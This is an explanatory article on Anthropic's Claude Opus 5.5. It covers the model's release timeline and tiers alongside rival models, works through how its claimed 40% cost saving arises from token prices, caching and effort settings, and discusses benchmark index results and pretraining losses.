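# Claude Opus 5.5, its cost, its abilities and its safety tests

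## What Anthropic released and which models it is compared with

Claude Opus 5.5 is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code in response to instructions. The AI company Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026 as the first model in the Claude 5.5 family. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and that running it is 40% cheaper than running Claude Opus 5, the model it replaced. Fable 5.1, released three weeks earlier, was then Anthropic's top model for general use. Opus 5.5 is no longer the strongest model open to the public, because Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both released stronger ones in November 2026.

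Opus 5.5 is generally available. Subscribers to the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans can use it in the Claude apps. Developers can use it through Anthropic's Claude Platform, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*. On launch day, Anthropic raised the usage limits on most of its paid plans. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that the model produces answers over 30% faster than Opus 5.

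Anthropic supported its performance claim with benchmark scores and anecdotes. In one of its own tests, it asked the model to cut load times on every page of a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. A tester outside the company had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt and scored Opus 5.5's version highest, for its graphics and polish. The load-time result is at least a success rate, though on a task Anthropic picked, while the game result comes from one person's trial.

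Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on its automated behavioral audit, an alignment test that scores a model's conduct in thousands of simulated scenarios. Outside evaluators also tested the model before release, including METR and Frontier Design, which Reuters described as independent AI safety research groups in a report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026).

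### The tiers of Claude models

Anthropic sells its models in tiers whose names stay the same while the version numbers rise. Haiku is the cheapest and fastest. Claude Platform Docs' *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes it as suited to bulk work that has to be fast, such as sorting messages into categories or pulling figures out of documents. Sonnet is the next tier up. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic recommends it for everyday tasks with clear limits, such as fixing a bug or making a set of slides, and Opus for complex work that needs careful judgment. Osmani (2026), in *Which Claude model should you build with?*, a guide on Anthropic's developer blog, points out that even with an exact specification, moving a large body of code to a new system can still be hard enough to need Opus.

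Anthropic's top tier, above Opus, has two names. Anthropic opened it to general use on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 passed requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure, in a programme with the US government. The names reflect the shared model, since *fabula* and *mythos* both mean "that which is told", according to an Anthropic footnote cited in Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache* (2026). Vonk also reports that a US government directive forced Fable 5 offline three days after launch.

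Versions 5.1 and 5.2 kept the split. Access to Mythos has widened somewhat, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply through verification programmes.

Mythos 5.1 is the same model that the public knows as Fable 5.1, so their scores on ordinary coding or office work should be nearly interchangeable. In cybersecurity and biology, Fable's safeguards can stop it from finishing a task itself, so a Mythos score is a better guide to what the underlying model can do. Opus 5.5 is the first Opus model to launch with safeguards of a similar class to Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic left them on during its benchmark runs. When the safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 finished the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finished those in biology and in the development of language models. Anthropic thinks this probably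 lowered Opus 5.5's scores.

### The order of releases

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in an autumn when many other models came out, and nearly every comparison in the launch material involves a model that was only weeks old.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Bearing on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | Its predecessor, and the baseline for the 40% saving |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The level it reaches "on most work" |
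| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Its main outside rival at launch |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown | Comes ten days before the launch |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| 28 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Its cheaper companion in the same family |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The first Claude models to overtake it |
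| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | The newer version of its main outside rival |

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra probably marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Nine days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. The essay's date comes from a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

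During these months, Anthropic's Opus models were catching up with its top-tier Fable models, while the company kept improving Fable. Opus 5 came out 45 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it came close to Fable 5 at half the price. Opus 5.5 came out only 21 days after Fable 5.1 and, according to Anthropic, matched it on most work. Fable 5.2 came out 48 days after Opus 5.5.

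The newer Fable is clearly the stronger model. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that it performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic reports that the new models produced a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. On the day of the release, Osmani advised developers to move up to Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects and for long runs without supervision, but to start with Opus 5.5 for most other work. Opus 5.5 was then the default model in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software.

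OpenAI responded eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the company's two main lines, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, noted that the new Astra has the same list price as Fable 5.2. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI made this comparison itself, and the Fable result leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model took over. Fable 5.2 had already passed Opus 5.5, so the order of Astra and Fable does not affect Opus 5.5's standing.

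### Terms that recur in the tests

A *token* is the unit of text by which providers measure and bill the use of a model, roughly a short word or part of one. Opus 5.5 can take in a million tokens at once, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a lower price per token doesn't necessarily mean a lower bill. For example, the same passage comes to about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5. Claude Platform Docs attribute the difference to a method that Anthropic has used since Claude 4.7. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both came later than that, so this difference should not affect a comparison of their prices.

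An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. One early tester used Opus 5.5 as an agent to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that Anthropic says would have taken a team of engineers weeks.

The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds back the results and controls when it stops. Claude Code is one example. Fable 5 could work for days at a time in such a harness, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*. A better harness can raise a model's score, so careful evaluators state which one they used. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents, runs models in Claude Code and lists Opus 5 at 51.8%. Anthropic got 52.3% for the same model in its own setup. The difference is well within the margin of error, which is some reassurance that Anthropic's setup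 did not inflate the score.

The *effort level* is a setting (low, medium, high, xhigh or max) that controls how much a Claude model thinks and works before it answers. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic ran its published benchmarks of the model at max, and the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score comes from xhigh. The launch scores therefore come from slower and more expensive settings than the default. Osmani warns that more effort will not supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks, and that each step beyond high can cost as much as moving to a higher-tier model.

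A *system card* is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. It can include results that a launch announcement would be unlikely to lead with. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

### "Most capable" and "level with Fable 5.1"

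Press reports of the launch often presented two claims together. In a report that BNN Bloomberg published as *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Reuters wrote that Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most powerful model to date, and in the next paragraph that it performs on par with Fable 5.1 on most tasks. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, reports that the company called it its most capable model so far, with performance "close to" Fable 5.1's.

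The claim that Opus 5.5 comes close to Fable 5.1 differs from the claim that it matches Fable 5.1 on most work. If it only comes close, it is the weaker model, but if it matches Fable 5.1 on most work, it may be better or worse on the rest. To be Anthropic's most capable model, Opus 5.5 would have to beat Fable 5.1 overall, under some agreed way of combining the results.

Anthropic's claims about Opus 5.5 vary in scope. The broadest, in the announcement, is "the new leading model", without specifying at what. The product page more carefully calls it "our most capable Opus model yet", which ranks it above Opus 5 but doesn't compare it with Fable. Anthropic also called Opus 5.5 the strongest-performing model it had tested, but was referring to alignment, as measured by the behavioral audit. Oberoi repeated the phrase without mentioning the audit and then discussed the dangers of such strength,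 turning a claim about good conduct into one about ability.

Evidence from September 2026 suggests that Opus 5.5 is roughly on par with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and ahead of them in many areas. In the system card, Anthropic claims only that it "matches or exceeds" them on many evaluations. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, went further and judged that its benchmark scores "largely exceed" those of Fable 5.1. The best outside support for this stronger claim comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines ten evaluations into a single index. Around the time of the launch, it ranked Opus 5.5 first among 212 models, with a score of 58 against a median of 25. It ran the model at max effort, and Opus 5.5 produced 260 million tokens to complete the index, about three times the median.

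## Where the 40% saving comes from

Developers who call a Claude model from their own software pay for every token, at a rate that depends on the kind of token. *Input* is text the developer sends to the model. *Output* is everything the model writes, including the reasoning it works through before it answers. The other two kinds come from caching: Anthropic stores text that the model has already processed, so that the developer can send it again cheaply. A *cache write* stores the text the first time and costs a quarter more than ordinary input. A *cache read* is the same text sent again, at a small fraction of the input price. The cost of a task is then a simple sum:

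cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + (cache-write tokens × write price) + (cache-read tokens × read price)

Anthropic attributes the 40% saving to lower prices and fewer tokens. The prices are public, so anyone can check that part of the claim. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) lists the old prices as of July, and Vonk (2026) compares them with the new ones in *Claude Opus 5.5: Fable-level work for less than half the token price*.

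| Price per million tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $5.00 | $4.00 | −20% |
| Output | $25.00 | $20.00 | −20% |
| Cache write | $6.25 | $5.00 | −20% |
| Cache read | $0.50 | $0.20 | −60% |

The price cut for cache reads is three times as large as the other price cuts. A cache read cost 10% of the input price on Opus 5 and costs 5% on Opus 5.5. Caching saves money as soon as a developer sends the same text twice. A million tokens sent twice to Opus 5.5 cost $8.00 as ordinary input and $5.20 as one cache write and one cache read.

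The stored copy expires after five minutes, unless the developer pays a higher write price of $8.00 per million tokens to keep it for an hour. Once the copy expires, the software has to write the text again, at 25 times the price of reading it. The same prices apply however much of the million-token window a request fills, according to *Claude Opus 5.5: Cheaper at Default Effort, Pricier at Max*, from the technology site Digital Matters (2026).

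### An agent's bill on both models

Cache reads matter so much for agents because the model keeps no memory between steps. At each step, the harness has to send the whole record of the work so far, and the model has already processed almost all of it.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and adds 50,000 tokens of files and results to its record at each step, filling the million-token window by the end. The harness writes each addition to the cache once, for a total of 1 million cache-write tokens. It resends the first addition 19 times, the second 18 times and so on, for a total of 9.5 million cache-read tokens, or about 10 million. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens at each step, it produces 0.2 million output tokens.

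| Kind of token | Number | Cost on Opus 5 | Cost on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 10 million | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Cache writes | 1 million | $6.25 | $5.00 |
| Output | 0.2 million | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | | $16.25 | $11.00 |

The run costs 32% less on Opus 5.5 even if both models use the same number of tokens. Cheaper cache reads account for $3.00 of the $5.25 saved. The saving reaches 40%, for a bill of $9.75, if Opus 5.5 also uses about 11% fewer tokens of every kind.

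An agent would need to take only slightly fewer steps to reach the 40% saving. Each step resends all the earlier ones, so cutting a few steps reduces cache reads by a larger proportion. If Opus 5.5 finished the same job in 18 steps instead of 20, cache reads would fall by a fifth, writes and output would fall by a tenth, and the saving would be almost exactly 40%.

On work that doesn't use the cache, the lower prices save 20%, so the model has to use 25% fewer tokens to bring the total saving to 40%.

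The lower prices alone save 20% of the old bill, plus another 40% of the part spent on cache reads.

| Cache reads as a share of the Opus 5 bill | Saving from prices alone | Change in tokens that gives a 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% fewer |
| One quarter | 30% | 14% fewer |
| One half | 40% | No change |
| Three quarters | 50% | 20% more |

On its product page, Anthropic calls cache reads "a large share" of the cost of long-running agentic work. Vonk reports a stronger claim from the company, that they make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. The stronger claim is plausible for agents that take many small steps. For example, an agent that takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, 500 of them its own output, would spend about two thirds of its Opus 5 bill on cache reads. The new prices alone would cut that bill by 47%.

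If cache reads really are most of the cost of agentic and coding work, the saving on that work should exceed 40% even if Opus 5.5 uses as many tokens as Opus 5. Anthropic's figure could still be right for such work if Opus 5.5 uses more tokens on it, but more likely the "typical workloads" behind the estimate include a good deal of other work with less caching.

### Which workloads and which effort level

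In the opening lines of its announcement, Anthropic claims the 40% saving without conditions. According to Vonk, Anthropic says elsewhere in the announcement that the figure holds at default settings. On the product page, Anthropic calls the 40% an estimate for "typical workloads billed by token", but does not define a typical workload or give the token counts behind the estimate.

The default settings matter a great deal because they differ between the two models. Opus 5 ran at high effort unless the user chose otherwise, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a comparison at default settings is between Opus 5 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium.

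The effort level can change a bill far more than a 20% price cut can. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 wrote around eight times as many tokens at max effort as at low. The setting is also harder to avoid on Opus 5.5 because, as Vonk notes, users can no longer turn off the model's reasoning.

Digital Matters concluded that the lower per-token price accounts for 20 points of the saving and the lower default for most of the rest. Without caching, the rest must come from using fewer tokens, though some of that reduction may be due to a more economical model rather than the lower default. For agents, the conclusion understates the cache's share. In the 20-step run above, prices alone save 32%, which leaves only 8 points for the lower default and the more economical model together.

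The lower default is a real saving if Opus 5.5 at medium works as well as Opus 5 did at high, which outsiders can test. Users could already have paid less in July by turning Opus 5 down to medium, but they would have got worse work, at least on hard tasks.

*Claude Opus 5 pricing*, a blog post by CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, repeats two customer reports that Anthropic published. Box, which manages files for businesses, measured Opus 5.5 using a third of the tokens that Opus 5 did. If that applied to every kind of token, Box's bill would fall by at least 73%, far more than the typical saving Anthropic claims. Noyan Tokgozoglu, a global head of AI engineering, reported that agentic coding cost 40% to 50% less at matched quality. Tokgozoglu's comparison is more useful because it holds quality constant and lets the effort level vary. However, Anthropic chose which customers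 to quote, so their savings may be larger than is typical.

### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis, whose index ranked Opus 5.5 first at launch, also records what each model costs to run. It calculates the cost of each evaluation from the prices of all token types, divides that by the number of tasks, and averages the results with the same weights as the index score.

The firm's July and September scores aren't directly comparable, because it made the index harder in between. Opus 5 scored 61 in July, and Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test that the leading models had nearly mastered, and added one test on office work and one on long documents. Later changes included a harder version of Terminal-Bench, the coding test. Opus 5 at max effort scored 89% on the old version and 49% on the new one. Opus 5 scored 51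 on the revised index, so Opus 5.5 gained about 7 points on its predecessor, although the firm made some smaller revisions before the September launch.

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again on 27 October, introducing version 5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Opus 5.5 coincidentally scored 58 again, while Opus 5 dropped to 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*.

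| Version of the index | Opus 5 at max effort | Opus 5.5 at max effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, in use in July 2026 | 61, at $2.03 per task | Not yet released |
| 4.3, in use in September 2026 | 51 | 58, at $5.98 per task |
| 5, from 27 October 2026 | 44, at $11.82 per task | 58, at $10.04 per task |

Costs, like scores, can only be compared within a row. Anthropic charged the same for Opus 5 throughout, yet its cost per task rose almost sixfold between July and the autumn. Harder tasks take more tokens, and Artificial Analysis also seems to have changed how it averages costs. In June it divided the total cost by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026), without the weights it now applies. Comparing the July cost of Opus 5 with the September cost of Opus 5.5 would wrongly suggest that the new model costs three times as much.

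At max effort on the September version, Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 output tokens per task, including reasoning, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, Digital Matters reported from the firm's data. That is a 63% increase, and a 20% price cut can offset an increase of at most 25%. Output for an average task therefore cost about $2.38 on Opus 5.5 and $1.83 on Opus 5. Cheaper cache reads did not make up the difference, so Opus 5.5 cost more to run overall.

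Artificial Analysis spent $8,708.20 running Opus 5.5 through the whole index. The 260 million output tokens, at $20 per million, came to about $5,200, or 60% of the bill. When a model reasons at such length, most of the money goes on output tokens, whose price fell by only 20%.

On version 5 the order is reversed, and Opus 5.5 at max effort costs 15% less per task than Opus 5. One likely reason is that the firm added two tests in which an agent works through long tasks in software and science, which involve many cache reads. But the price cuts alone would have saved 20%, so Opus 5.5 must still have used more tokens than Opus 5 at this setting, and "fewer tokens per task" is not a fair description of it at max effort on either version.

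The result at medium effort, the default setting, is much more favorable to Anthropic. Digital Matters reported that on the September version, Opus 5.5 at medium matched the score of Opus 5 at max for a little over a fifth of the cost. Lower prices alone cannot explain that drop, because even a bill made up entirely of cache reads would fall by only 60%. The model must also have used far fewer tokens. This is the best answer to the objection about the lower default, since on this index at least, Opus 5.5 at medium scores as well as Opus 5 did at any setting.

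A typical customer probably saves less than the four fifths found by comparing with Opus 5 at max. Most people presumably left Opus 5 at its default of high, which cost less, so their saving depends on what they paid at that setting. The comparison with max does make the 40% claim look modest.

On version 5, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and cost $0.98 per task. At max effort, it scores 23 points higher and costs ten times as much. Opus 5.5 at low effort is much cheaper than Opus 5 at max, but scores 9 points lower. The firm also found that effort settings matter more on version 5 than they did before. Longer reasoning helps more on harder tasks, so medium effort may not match the old model's best on the most difficult work.

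### Fast mode, batches and processing in the US

Fast mode is one of three options that change the prices in the first table. According to Anthropic, it produces output up to 2.5 times faster and costs twice as much, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Opus 5 had a fast mode with the same increase in speed, also at double the price, as The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reported. Someone who moves from that mode to fast Opus 5.5 pays 20% less per token. Someone who moves from ordinary Opus 5 to fast Opus 5.5 pays 60% more per token, and without caching would need 37.5% fewer tokens to break even. Digital Matters reports that developers cannot get fast mode through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

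Batch processing halves the price for developers who can wait for their results. On Opus 5.5, it costs $2 for input and $10 for output. Opus 5 had the same discount, so switching models still saves batch users 20% per token.

Anthropic charges 10% more for input and output when an organization needs its data to stay in the United States while the model works on it. Even with this surcharge, Opus 5.5 is 12% cheaper per token than Opus 5 was without it.

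### Who saves 40%, who saves less and who pays more

Developers who run agents at the default effort level are the most likely to save 40% or more, provided the agents work without long pauses. An agent that often waits more than five minutes for a person to reply has to write its record to the cache again each time. Cache writes are only 20% cheaper, so the saving shrinks towards 20%.

Applications that send many short, unrelated messages also save less. Anthropic caches only prompts of at least 512 tokens, according to Digital Matters, so a program that sorts one-line customer messages may have nothing to cache. Its owner would still save 20%, plus any saving from the model writing less.

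The new default also makes no difference to developers whose software sets the effort level. A program that ran Opus 5 at high effort will run Opus 5.5 at high effort too, and one already set to medium will stay at medium. To get the saving the index results suggest, these developers would have to test whether a lower setting is now good enough for their work.

Subscribers on a fixed monthly plan don't pay by the token, so the 40% saving does not apply to them directly. Oberoi reported that they got higher usage limits instead.

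Despite its lower prices, Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 if it uses enough extra tokens. Without caching, the bill rises once token use grows by more than 25%. That threshold is 48% in the 20-step agent run, and 67% if cache reads made up half of the old bill. Few people will exceed these thresholds at medium effort, but many could at max, the setting Anthropic used for most of its published benchmark scores. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 cost more than four times as much at max as at medium. A company that moves from Opus 5 at its default effort to Opus 5.5 at max, hoping to match the announced scores, should expect a larger bill.

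## How Opus 5.5 compares in price with Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and rivals

On 22 September 2026, Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1, which was three weeks older, cost $10 and $50, though Anthropic said the two models did equally good work on most tasks. Opus 5.5 was 60% cheaper for input, output and cache writes ($5 against $12.50 for cache writes). It was only 20% cheaper for cache reads, which Vonk lists at $0.20 for Opus 5.5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1.

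Anthropic had just cut the price of Fable's cache reads by three quarters, leaving Fable's other prices alone. Cache reads on Opus 5 still cost $0.50, so for three weeks they were twice as expensive on the cheaper tier as on the top tier. Long agent runs use more cache reads than any other kind of token.

The table shows what four jobs would cost at these prices if every model used the same number of tokens. The 20-step and 100-step runs are the ones from the previous section. The 400-step run is set up like the 100-step one, with each step adding 2,000 tokens, 500 of them the model's own output.

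| Job | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million input and 200,000 output tokens, no caching | $10.00 | $20.00 | $8.00 | −60% |
| 20 steps of 50,000 tokens | $16.25 | $25.00 | $11.00 | −56% |
| 100 steps of 2,000 tokens | $7.45 | $7.48 | $3.98 | −47% |
| 400 steps of 2,000 tokens | $89.80 | $59.90 | $39.92 | −33% |

The discount shrinks as runs get longer, but it falls to a third only on a very long run of small steps. Opus 5.5 could use two and a half times as many tokens as Fable 5.1 on the uncached job before costing more, and one and a half times as many on the 400-step run.

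### Why Anthropic undercut its own top model

The table suggests one reason for the new prices. At 100 steps Opus 5 cost as much as Fable 5.1, and at 400 steps it cost 50% more, though it was the weaker model. Without a price change, developers with long-running agents would have had no reason to use Opus.

Anthropic also seems to set prices by tier rather than by how well a model scores. Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices as Fable 5, although it was a better model. The tiers are probably based on model size, since a larger model needs more computation for each token it reads or writes. A Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the models underlying Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as progressively larger. If Opus 5.5 is also smaller than Fable 5.1, Anthropic can charge less for it without necessarily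 earning less per token.

Competitors' prices were a third reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cost $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5, and xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before at $2 and $6.

This left little to justify Fable 5.1's price. Anthropic scores its models on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reported scores of 174.6 for Fable 5.1 and 177.4 for Opus 5.5. A combined score can hide tasks on which Fable 5.1 was better, and "most work" implies that there were some. Anthropic also tested its models in their best internal configurations, so a customer who runs Opus 5.5 at its default effort may get worse results than that score suggests. Still, anyone paying two and a half times as much for Fable 5.1 after 22 September needed evidence from their own tasks that it was worth the extra money.

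For organizations with access to Mythos 5.1, price was not the only consideration, because Mythos has fewer safeguards than Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's lower price does not help a security team if the model hands the team's requests over to Opus 4.8.

### How a cheaper model catches up within weeks

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss means a better model at this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses for the first time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote the essay in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

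| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5.1, so it already predicted text better before reinforcement learning began. Its low price does not come from training a weaker base model more heavily on benchmark-like tasks.

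The second stage of training also matters a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The August model in the table has both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5, which suggests that Opus 5.5 owes part of its ability to later training. The same drop in loss also doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. According to an analysis by the evaluator METR, cited by 机器之心, OpenAI's losses have fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

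The unreleased models also make the three-week gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 less surprising. By August Anthropic had a model that slightly outscored Fable 5.1, and by September it had one that outscored Fable 5.2. The gap reflects when Anthropic chose to sell each model, and work on Opus 5.5 must have started long before Fable 5.1 went on sale.

Kaplan attributes the longer trend to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same amount of computation, and argues that it has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that outsiders generally overestimate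 the computation behind Claude.

Better methods can make a model cheaper to use as well as to train. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training text therefore spends the same on training but half as much on each token served. The smaller model is usually somewhat worse, but better methods can more than make up for that, in which case customers get the old quality at a lower running cost.

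Kaplan thinks computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use it. Opus 5.5 may therefore have been expensive to develop even though its final training run used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. This is a problem for regulators, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

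Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters Opus 5.5 has or how much computation its training took. McCandlish's "most" may not include Opus 5.5. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks that training Opus 5.5 and the Fable models probably took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nesov also guesses that Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods equivalent to about three times as much computation. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a model of the same level would need only 10<sup>26</sup> with these methods. That would explain the price well, but Nesov is guessing from outside the company. In the same comment, Nesov cut an estimate of the size of the Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion because the old estimate did not fit McCandlish's figure.

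### OpenAI's price cut and the open-weight models

Anthropic's new prices looked competitive for about an hour, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna (Willison, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*). Sol cost $2 and $10, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed the cut to improvements in caching and in inference, the running of a finished model (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The cut came too soon after Opus 5.5 to have been a reaction to it.

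GPT-5.6 Sol's old prices were promotional, and OpenAI had scheduled a 25% rise for November, to $5 and $25. GPT-6 Sol was 60% cheaper than those scheduled prices.

The table compares prices when Opus 5.5 launched. The last three models come from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, Chinese companies known for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Franzen collected the prices for these three, which are what each developer charges for its own service.

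| Price per million tokens, September 2026 | Input | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32 | | $3.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | | $1.98 |

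Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same prices except for caching. In the 100-step run, cache reads alone would cost $9.90 on Astra, $2.48 on Fable 5.1, and $1.98 on both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Because Sol and Opus 5.5 cost the same for cache reads, Sol's price advantage narrows on long runs. If OpenAI bills new text as ordinary input, the whole run costs $2.88 on Sol, 28% less than on Opus 5.5 instead of 50% less.

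Open-weight models vary widely in price. Kimi K3 is only a quarter cheaper than Opus 5.5, while output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5's outside peak hours.

### Price per token and cost per finished task

Prices per token don't account for how many tokens each model uses on the same job. Reuters, in a report carried by Deccan Chronicle, relayed Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a software development benchmark at roughly a third of the cost. The two models had the same input and output prices, but Opus 5.5's cache reads were half the price, which could at most have halved the bill. The rest of the difference must come from using fewer tokens, at least a third fewer if the reduction was even across all types of token.

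That comparison went out of date the same day, when GPT-6 Sol replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. If the new Sol used as many tokens as the old one at half the price, Opus 5.5 would still be cheaper on that benchmark, but by a third instead of two thirds.

The choice of effort level widens the price range further. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's smallest new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At low effort, the drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At max effort, it took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much.

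Failed attempts also cost money. If a developer can recognize a failure and simply try again, then on average:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

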